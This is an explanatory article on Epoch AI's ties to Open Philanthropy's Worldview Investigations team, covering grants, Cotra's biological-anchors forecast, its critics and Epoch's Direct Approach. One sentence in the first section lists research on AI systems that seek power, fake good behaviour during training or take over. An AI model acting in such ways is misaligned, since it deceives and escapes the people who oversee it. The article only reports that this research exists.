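# Epoch AI and Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team

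## The two organisations, their shared method and the money between them

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence and studies where the technology is heading. The Worldview Investigations team was a small research group inside Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. From 2020 onwards the team published long reports on transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In two of these reports, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson forecast its development by estimating how much computing power it would take to train and when somebody could pay for that much. Funded largely by Open Philanthropy, Epoch explained Cotra's forecast, measured many of the quantities used in such forecasts, programmed Davidson's model and proposed a different way to make Cotra's central estimate.

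### The Worldview Investigations team

Open Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give. Its main partner has been Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Coefficient Giving (2025) said in a press release that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. The causes include global health, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI, and there is no common measure for deciding how much each should get. For AI, the amount depends on beliefs about the future, since a grantmaker who expects transformative AI within twenty years has reason to spend far more on it now than one who expects it in two hundred.

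The team's job was to examine those beliefs and write them down. Joe Carlsmith, who later led the team, says in his November 2025 farewell post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, that it began around the time he arrived at the start of 2019. According to Open Philanthropy's staff biography of Davidson, who arrived in January 2020, his work on whether transformative AI might come soon informed how much capital AI risk should receive relative to other areas.

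Carlsmith remembers an early summary of the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and he groups the reports under those four headings. The "soon" reports are Cotra's 2020 forecast from biological anchors, Carlsmith's 2020 report on how much computation the human brain performs, and Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors", which estimates when AI will arrive from the track record of other technologies, without considering the technical details of AI. The "fast" report is Davidson's 2023 work on takeoff, the passage from partial to full automation of cognitive work. The "big" reports are Davidson's on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth and David Roodman's model of world output over the very long run, although Roodman was not officially on the team. The "bad" group is the largest and includes Carlsmith's work on AI systems that seek power or fake good behaviour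 during training, Cotra's on AI takeover, and work by Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, with Rose Hadshar, on coups that AI might make possible.

The team wanted a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff to be able to follow the argument and either accept it or show where it went wrong, which was an unusual standard for writing of this kind. One model was the charity evaluator GiveWell, which publishes its calculations on the cost-effectiveness of anti-malarial bednets. Carlsmith concedes that the team never expected most readers to engage so closely. The team also used outside review. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* notes that Davidson's growth report has an appendix of links to reviews by economists, including his exchanges with the sceptical ones. In the same list, dated October 2024, Open Philanthropy disclaims any "institutional view"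 on AI and adds that its staff and grantees often disagree. The forecasts are therefore the views of the people who wrote them, although the foundation wanted them for its own decisions.

Cotra, Carlsmith, Davidson and Finnveden have all since left. Davidson joined Forethought, a research organisation, in early 2025, and has also worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. Finnveden joined the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that summer. Carlsmith left on 31 October 2025 and now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016, led its technical AI safety programme in 2024 and helped with the strategy for its AI giving in 2025. She is now on the technical staff of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*.

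Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), less than three weeks after Carlsmith left. His job title still included the Worldview Investigations team's name in July 2025, but he does not say whether the team continued without him.

### Epoch AI

Epoch started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on machine-learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. In early 2022 they published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, with estimates of the computing power used to train more than a hundred models from across the field's history. The paper did well, and the group became an organisation. Epoch dates its founding to April 2022 in its impact report for that year.

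Epoch AI launched publicly in June. *Announcing Epoch* lists the founding team as Jaime Sevilla (director), Tamay Besiroglu (associate director), Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. The nonprofit Rethink Priorities was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, receiving money on its behalf and handling the administration. Epoch also named two advisers, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson and Tom Davidson from Open Philanthropy.

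At that point Epoch's mission was to clarify for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers when and how transformative AI would arrive. This was close to the "soon" and "fast" parts of the team's programme. Epoch planned to measure trends in machine learning and use them to build quantitative forecasting models, which would in turn show which trends were worth measuring. By the launch, Ho had already written explainers of two Open Philanthropy forecasts, Davidson's semi-informative priors and Cotra's.

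Epoch had 13 staff at the time of its first impact report and 23 by April 2026, only three of them founders. Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, while Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that wants to help automate work. The different aims of Apollo and Mechanize give some idea of the range of opinion inside Epoch. Epoch now maintains databases of models, chips and data centres, evaluates new models and does paid consulting. It also produced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems commissioned by OpenAI for testing AI. Forecasting transformative AI is one part of Epoch's mission, which Sevilla describes in *What is Epoch?* (2025) as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI.

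### Forecasting from compute

Training an AI model consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers as it works through data. One such step is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The total number of FLOP that go into training a model measures its training compute. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

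Compute-centric forecasting estimates how much training compute a given capability needs and when that much will be affordable. It has four inputs:

- Training requirements are the compute that it would take to train the AI in question with the algorithms of a stated year.
- Spending is what a developer will pay for a single training run.
- Hardware price is the cost of computation, which forecasters usually turn around and express as FLOP per dollar.
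- Algorithmic progress is the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute.

Spending times FLOP per dollar gives physical training compute, the number of operations the chips carry out. Multiplying that by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year gives effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed in the base year to reach the same performance.

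Take some round numbers, chosen for illustration. A developer spends $1 billion on a training run, each dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and algorithms have become 100 times more efficient since the base year:

10⁹ dollars × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar × 10² = 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute

The chips have carried out only 10²⁷ operations, and better algorithms account for the other factor of a hundred. Suppose the capability requires 10³⁰ FLOP with base-year algorithms. The run then falls short by a factor of ten. Twice the spending, twice the FLOP per dollar and algorithms 2.5 times better would close the gap, because 2 × 2 × 2.5 = 10. The forecast is the year in which growth in the three inputs closes that gap. A forecaster can equally well treat algorithmic progress as lowering the requirement, but doing both would count the same progress twice.

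Researchers can measure past trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, although algorithmic progress is harder to measure than a price. They have no such record for training requirements, because nobody had built the system in question when the forecasters made their estimates. Errors in the estimated requirement can be very large, but growth in the other three inputs reduces their effect on the forecast date. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, a requirement a thousand times higher delays that date by six years.

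A more basic objection is that compute may not be what is missing. The method assumes that some amount of compute would be enough to build advanced AI with the algorithms of the stated year. Someone who thinks advanced AI needs an idea nobody has had yet will see little meaning in the compute requirement, and better data on chips or budgets will not change that person's mind.

This split between what can and can't be measured largely explains how the two organisations' work fitted together. Cotra estimated the requirement by comparison with brains and evolution, and Epoch's later Direct Approach estimated it from the observed performance of language models. Epoch's databases bear mostly on the other three inputs.

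### The grants

Open Philanthropy has made nine grants to Epoch AI, including those made under its new name. The dates and amounts below come from Epoch's *Funders* page.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
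| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Total | $47,845,707 | |

Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) dates the two-year, $4,132,488 award to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does, and neither organisation explains the difference. If Good Ventures' date is right, Epoch went nearly two years without a new grant from its main funder and then received three within about three months.

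The early grants mattered most for the forecasting work. The $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy is the only funding Epoch mentions in its first impact report. Epoch was then trying to raise $6.07 million to cover two years from October 2023, and the April 2023 grant was larger than that target. About four-fifths of the $47.8 million total dates from 2024 or later, after Davidson's takeoff model and the Direct Approach had appeared, and the October 2026 grant alone makes up nearly half of the total. The total therefore overstates what the work on compute-centric forecasting cost.

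Only one grant matches the team's name. Open Philanthropy gave $188,558, about 0.4% of the total, to support Epoch's "worldview investigations", but does not say which work the money paid for. Most of the rest was general support, which Epoch could spend as it saw fit.

The foundation therefore funded Epoch as an organisation, and a grant doesn't show that anyone from the Worldview Investigations team worked on a particular study. The team's direct involvement was much narrower. Davidson advised Epoch from its launch and collaborated with it on the takeoff model and on a later study of post-training enhancements, which are cheap ways of improving a model after its main training. Epoch's own staff produced the explainers, the data on training compute and the Direct Approach. The *Compute Trends* paper came out before the first of these grants.

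### Independence

The other donations for which Epoch's page gives amounts total about $2.2 million, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several others. Coefficient Giving therefore accounts for roughly 96% of the listed money. That figure somewhat overstates Epoch's dependence because it leaves out gifts under $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant for which Epoch gives no amount, and payments from clients. The clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office, the British government's technology department and the hedge fund Bridgewater, but Epoch does not publish what they pay.

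Epoch AI says that it does not lobby or recommend policies, and that it wants to be free to publish what it believes "independently of who funded the research". When choosing partners, it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable, and it promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It also discloses that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. But Epoch told contributors to FrontierMath about funding from OpenAI, a client, only if they asked. Sevilla called this a mistake in 2025 and promised to tell all contributors in future.

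These rules deal mainly with clients and less with a donor that supplies most of the philanthropic money. The two organisations have also shared people. Davidson was on Open Philanthropy's staff and advising Epoch when the first grant arrived. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) does not name the staff behind the recommendation, so it is unknown whether Davidson had any part in it. When Epoch set up its own corporation, the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024) listed him as vice president. The post was unpaid and took an hour a week, according to the 2024 tax return in Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*. Davidson says on his personal website, *Tom Davidson*, that he is on Epoch's board. Cotra probably is too, since Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* groups her with Davidson, Sevilla and the head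 of operations, separately from the staff and the advisers.

None of this is evidence that Open Philanthropy shaped an Epoch result, and Epoch later published a rival to Cotra's method of estimating training requirements. Influence more likely came through the method that Epoch and the team both started with, and through Davidson, who advised Epoch while working for the team. Agreement between their forecasts is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

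## Biological anchors: Epoch's explainers and its revised inputs

Cotra's 2020 forecast estimates when a developer will be able to afford to train a "transformative model", an AI model that would count as transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. The report is a draft of more than 200 pages. In May 2022 Epoch AI published a short guide to it by Anson Ho. He suspected that few people had read the full report, although it was already influencing work on AI governance.

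Ho describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI. The date estimated for this route is a "soft upper bound" because a cleverer method might get there sooner.

### The six anchors

Cotra needed to know how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she asked how much computation had gone into "training" a brain. That could mean the learning done in childhood or all of evolution. She worked out six answers, called them biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

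| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-like network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-like network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
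| Long horizon | Training a brain-like network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All too low | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors count computation directly. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as fast as a nematode worm. The total is 17 orders of magnitude more compute than Google used for PaLM, a 2022 large language model. The lifetime count was only about 10²⁷ FLOP, which Cotra thought too low because human technology is usually less efficient than nature's. Such a small requirement would also have meant a good chance that a model on the scale of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, was already transformative. She raised the median tenfold and gave the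 anchor little weight.

The three "horizon" anchors together hold 65% of the weight. They start from a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain, and ask how much data it would need:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds of training

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words of text. Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of the human brain, to allow for artificial networks being less efficient, according to *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary by Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky. Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra estimated how many using scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, its data and its performance. She then multiplied the number of examples by the length of each.

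That length, called the effective horizon length, is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The horizon may be a single sentence for a model answering true-or-false questions about that sentence, while for a model learning to do scientific research, it may take months to find out whether a change helped. Cotra called the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her model. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises her median requirement by a factor of about 300.

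Karnofsky explains why the right horizon is hard to settle. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay by doing it repeatedly, without training on whole essays. If the most important work can be split into short steps like this, a short horizon is enough. He thought Cotra leaned towards overestimating the compute needed on this point.

The genome anchor also assumes the brain's processing power but uses far fewer parameters. It likens training to evolution's search for a good genome, where feedback is rare, so it makes sense only with long horizons.

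### From requirement to date

The other half of the model estimates when someone could afford the required computation. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

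Combining the two halves gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model overstated the near-term chance, because of obstacles such as regulation, and understated the long-term chance, because researchers would probably find other routes by then.

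### Epoch's guides for readers

Ho's diagrams break the forecast into boxes for inputs, assumptions and limitations. Many link to the matching part of Cotra's report, so a reader who doubts the nematode figure can go straight to her reasoning for it. The Worldview Investigations team had hoped for that kind of scrutiny, but it was hard for readers who had only a 200-page draft.

A companion guide, Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), covers Davidson's 2021 report, which treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI but didn't. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events that have never happened, puts the chance of success after N failures at 1/(N + 2). After 65 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/67, or 1.5%. But the same rule gives an absurd 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, so Davidson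 set a much lower starting probability, based on the record of other ambitious technologies and of famous mathematical conjectures. He also tried counting trials by growth in compute and in research effort. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. By 2050 the probability was 11%, compared with Cotra's 47%.

Epoch AI later reviewed these and other forecasts and asked eight of its staff how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially right. It scaled each person's answers into weights that added up to one.

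| Model | Median date | Average weight | Range among staff |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2052 | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | After 2100 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Past shifts in economic growth | After 2100 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Rate of past AI insights | After 3000 | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 2064 | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

Epoch's staff found Cotra's the most compelling "inside-view" model, meaning one that reasons from the details of how AI develops. The 0.50 is a relative score, because even somebody who distrusted all five models had to divide the full weight among them. The staff also disagreed a good deal. Combining the five models using the staff's average weights gives a median of 2089.

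Epoch weighted the judgement-based forecasts separately, which gave a median of 2045. One was Cotra's 2022 update, which had a median of 2040. By then she had lowered her bar for what counted as transformative and become more confident that scaling up deep learning would reach it.

### Measuring what Cotra had assumed

Epoch's main contribution to the forecast was better data on its inputs. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied hardware price-performance in 2022, and Ben Cottier studied the cost of training runs in 2023. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu studied algorithmic progress in computer vision in 2022, and Epoch extended this work to language models in 2024.

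Of the revised inputs, the estimate of algorithmic progress moved furthest from Cotra's assumption, in more than one step. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or improves by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year, compared with Cotra's doubling time of 2 to 3.5 years. By 2023 Epoch's default range was 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.6 to 4.5, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The 2024 study found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports.

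Like Cotra, other forecasters gave low figures. Hadshar also cites a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected algorithms to improve by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 a year, and experts expected 1.4 to 1.7.

The table compares Cotra's growth rates for the years after 2025 with Epoch's trends, as quoted in John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which reruns Davidson's takeoff model.

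| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch's trends, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spending on a training run | 1.4× | 2.6× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.35× |
| Physical training compute | 1.9× | 4–5× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.4× | about 12× |

Epoch's figures for growth in spending and hardware multiply to only 3.5, less than the growth in physical compute that Epoch measured directly. Crox learned from Cottier that the hardware figure is sensitive to the choice of years. Training runs have also grown longer, which Cotra's model left out.

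Even 3× may now be too slow for some purposes. Using models from 2023 to 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that the compute needed to match an existing capability was falling by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains from post-training. Cotra's forecast depends on how fast the compute needed for something no model can do yet is falling, so MIRI's estimate of this "catch-up" progress can't simply replace the 3×.

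Spending has also kept rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in total compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These company-wide totals include the cost of serving customers, and spending on a single training run may grow more slowly. Still, they show no sign of the slowdown that Cotra expected after 2025.

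### Why the forecast came out late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asks why a forecast with such good premises produced a median that now looks about twenty years too late. He answers that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting algorithms to improve 1.3× a year when they actually improved about 3×.

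Over ten years, algorithms become about 14 times more efficient if their efficiency grows 1.3× a year, and about 59,000 times more efficient if it grows 3× a year.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since researchers could not optimise directly for a system nobody had built. But that adjustment was the smaller part of the error. Even a 16-month halving time gives only about 1.7× a year, or 180-fold over a decade, and 59,000 is more than 300 times that. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. In his account, matching AlexNet had become easy, with little left to improve, while work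 at the frontier still offered large gains.

His verdict on spending is fair for the years up to 2025, but not for later ones. Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run for 2025, and a comment under Crox's post cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is close for a forecast of this kind. For later years, she assumed spending would grow 1.4× a year, but the trend has been 2.6×.

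Alexander uses 3.6× both for the yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the growth in physical compute that Epoch measured. The Epoch figure fits the rest of his numbers, because 3.6 times 3.0 is roughly the 10.7× he gives for effective compute. But Cotra and Davidson's forecast was probably nearer 2.5×, which is the figure Crox gives for Davidson's original model and is close to the product of Cotra's own rates.

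A rough calculation supports the lower figure. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3 × 10³⁴. If effective compute grows 2.4× a year, it reaches that median in about 30 years, in 2050, which is close to Cotra's median. At 3.6× it gets there around 2041, and at 10.7× around 2031. This calculation leaves out the jump in spending before 2025 and the limits on later growth. The choice of horizon affects the date much less than the growth rate does. Moving from the medium to the long horizon adds six or seven years at Cotra's 2.4×, and two or three at the measured 10.7×.

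Alexander gives Epoch's numbers slightly too much credit for bringing Davidson's model to 2030. In Crox's rerun, those numbers alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a new assumption about how much AI research existing systems could already automate.

### Nostalgebraist and Yudkowsky

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model depended on one assumption, that Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. If it continues for long enough, even an absurd computing requirement becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast assumes some background conditions, and that Cotra's is still useful because it calculates a date if this one holds. Chips have kept improving, and at current growth rates the date no longer depends on decades more of progress. Nostalgebraist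 also remarked, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers, which turned out to matter far more than the main objection. That remark also supports the broader complaint that an elaborate model can depend on one or two casually chosen numbers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of MIRI, rejected the method itself. He did not believe that comparisons with brains and evolution showed anything about how much compute AI would need, and he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that researchers would look for a new paradigm if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds that most of this criticism attacks assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra did allow for other routes to transformative AI, but this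 is only a partial defence, because many readers took her median as a forecast rather than a soft upper bound.

Judging by current expectations, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but whether he was right about the reason is disputed. Alexander finds no new paradigm as of early 2026, and thinks deep learning succeeded sooner than Cotra expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that test-time compute, the extra computation a model does while working on an answer, is the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, because it improved AI without a matching increase in training compute, the only quantity Cotra's requirement measures. Alexander thinks the effect is too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. The growth rates above support his view, since they can account for most of the twenty-year gap without test-time compute.

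The anchors are harder to judge. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. The objection in the reply to Alexander is that averaging helps when sound estimates contain random errors, but not when the method behind them is unsound. If nematodes have no bearing on the compute AI needs, averaging in a lifetime anchor at the other extreme does not correct the mistake.

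Alexander also uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to rule out the shortest horizons. But METR measures how long the task is, while Cotra's horizon is how long the feedback loop in training needs to be. Karnofsky's essay example suggests that a model trained on short pieces of work may be able to do long ones.

Another weakness is Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a point from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. They therefore provide little evidence about algorithms in 2020, the year from which the model counts all later progress.

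Epoch's data on the other inputs could not settle this. Its later economic model, GATE, kept Cotra's method of estimating the training requirement, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* describes as most similar to Cotra's work, replaced the biological comparisons with evidence from language models.

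## The Direct Approach: training requirements from scaling laws

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch set out the Direct Approach in February 2023. Language models predict text better as training compute grows, following a smooth curve. Barnett and Besiroglu asked how far along that curve a model would have to be before an expert could not tell its writing from a person's.

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) criticised Cotra's model for having many adjustable inputs, with six anchors that together gave requirements spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. They also objected that it made predictions only about human-level AI, so nobody could test it on weaker systems along the way. Cotra had considered extrapolating from the performance of existing models, as Barnett notes in the accompanying blog post, *A proposed method for forecasting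 transformative AI*, but she was unsure what the vertical axis of such a graph should measure. Barnett proposed the loss, the quantity that developers already minimise in training. Davidson commented on the draft.

### From loss to a judge

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes next, measured in units called nats. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

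L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants. This is the Chinchilla scaling law, named after the model that the team then built. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third shrinks as D grows, but E stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the writer could always have written something else.

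In 2021 Barnett tried to forecast when the loss would reach a "human level", which he equated with E. Reaching E would take infinite compute under the formula, so the 2023 report instead works out how close to E the loss needs to get.

If E really is the entropy of human text, the loss above E equals a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

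KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that a person writes x, and q(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. The KL divergence is the average evidence, per token of human text, that a person rather than the model wrote the text. It is zero when p and q are equal for every x.

Suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities, starts undecided and reads one token at a time. Each token shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds by L − E on average. The judge stops at 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, which takes about 2.2 nats of evidence. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average evidence in the right direction is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. The judge needs about 1.76/(L − E) tokens to gather it.

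Human experts miss much of this evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person updates in the same direction as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant "slowdown factor":

tokens needed ≈ slowdown × 1.76 / (L − E)

They call the result the model's k-performance. To get from this to ability, they assume that "indistinguishability implies competence". Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Few games last that long, so the program must play at about grandmaster level. The reverse does not hold, since a program can be superb at Go while playing nothing like a person. Copying people well enough to fool an expert is therefore enough to match their ability, but other ways of matching it may need much less training, so the estimate is an upper bound on the training requirement.

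### A worked example

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues give A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Epoch AI prints A as 306 on the page for its interactive model, apparently a slip, which would roughly halve the final answer below.) Chinchilla's loss above E is then:

406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25 nats per token

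An ideal judge needs about 7 tokens to identify the model's text with 90% confidence. The middle guess among Epoch staff was a judge 53 times slower, who would need about 380 tokens.

For scientific research, the staff's middle guess was that a model should pass for human over about 21,000 tokens, nearly four papers of average length. That requires a loss only 1.76 × 53/21,000 ≈ 0.0044 nats above E. With the best split of compute between parameters and data, the excess loss is about 1,070/C^0.154, where C is training compute in FLOP. Setting this equal to 0.0044 gives roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, compared with about 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

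The small exponent makes the estimate of required compute extremely sensitive to its inputs. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that a hundred times more compute doubles the length over which a model can pass for human. The estimate is equally sensitive to the slowdown factor. If the judge is 10 times slower than the ideal one rather than 53 times, the compute requirement rises by a factor of about 50,000.

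Barnett and Besiroglu therefore ended up with a wide range like the one they had criticised. If the staff's guesses about the slowdown and the length of text are treated as independent, those two inputs alone produce an 80% range of about 18 orders of magnitude. The method's advantage over Cotra's model is that experiments could narrow the range. To measure the slowdown, Barnett and Besiroglu suggest paying volunteers to read text a word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person wrote it. They also suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute that AI needed is known.

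The central figure of 10³⁵ is also close to Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴. The two methods still gave very different dates, mainly because of Epoch's next step.

### The interactive model

In May 2023 Epoch turned the method into an interactive web page. The model draws a training requirement at random, calculates the year when projected effective compute passes it, and repeats this many times to get a probability for each year.

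Only some of the inputs came from historical data. Epoch polled its own staff on the slowdown factor, the length of text, the limits of algorithmic progress, gains from specialised hardware, and whether algorithms for transformative models would improve faster than those for computer vision. It called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective input.

Epoch then adjusted the requirement twice. The raw distribution gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, and a reader of the early notebook calculated that this implied a 12% chance that transformative AI already existed. The interactive model corrects for this by taking into account that training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Because the result is an upper bound, Epoch also multiplied each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement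 of 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². Epoch based this second adjustment on its judgement that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models of this type remained dominant.

The page now gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median is 2029 and the 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch warned that these figures illustrated what extrapolating the trends would predict, and were not the authors' "all-things-considered views".

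Earlier versions gave later dates. Hadshar reports 2036, and Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a May 2024 guide to the method, reports 2033.

| Version | Median | Other output |
|---|---:|---|
| Early notebook, as a reader reported it | About 2041 | – |
| Interactive model, original defaults | 2036 | 70% by 2050 |
| As reported in May 2024 | 2033 | 79% by 2100 |
| Final page | 2029 | 91% by 2100 |

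Revisions listed in Epoch's change log account for part of the movement. In July 2023 Epoch began allowing for the result being an upper bound, and replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with its estimate for computer vision. In October it raised the expected growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, because it decided to follow the trend for all significant training runs, not just the very largest. This was probably the most important revision. Ignoring the model's cap on spending, the middle of the old range implies about 18-fold growth between 2023 and 2029, and the middle of the new one nearly 700-fold. In January 2024 Epoch stopped assuming that transformative AI was certain to arrive this century, which had the opposite effect. It switched off the interactive controls on 5 March 2024 because they did not work with its new website. The log lists no change that accounts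 for the last step, from 2033 to 2029.

Liu's essay shows how much the date depends on these projections. Liu starts from nearly the same requirement, about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and assumes GPT-4's cost per FLOP, with no improvement in chips or algorithms. Training would then cost 200 years of world GDP, and Liu concludes that the first AGI will not be a scaled-up GPT.

Forecasters who accept the projections may still reject the model. When Hadshar ran it with the inputs that superforecasters had given in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, it produced a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2070. The same group gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the model produced 65%, and their direct answer was 16%.

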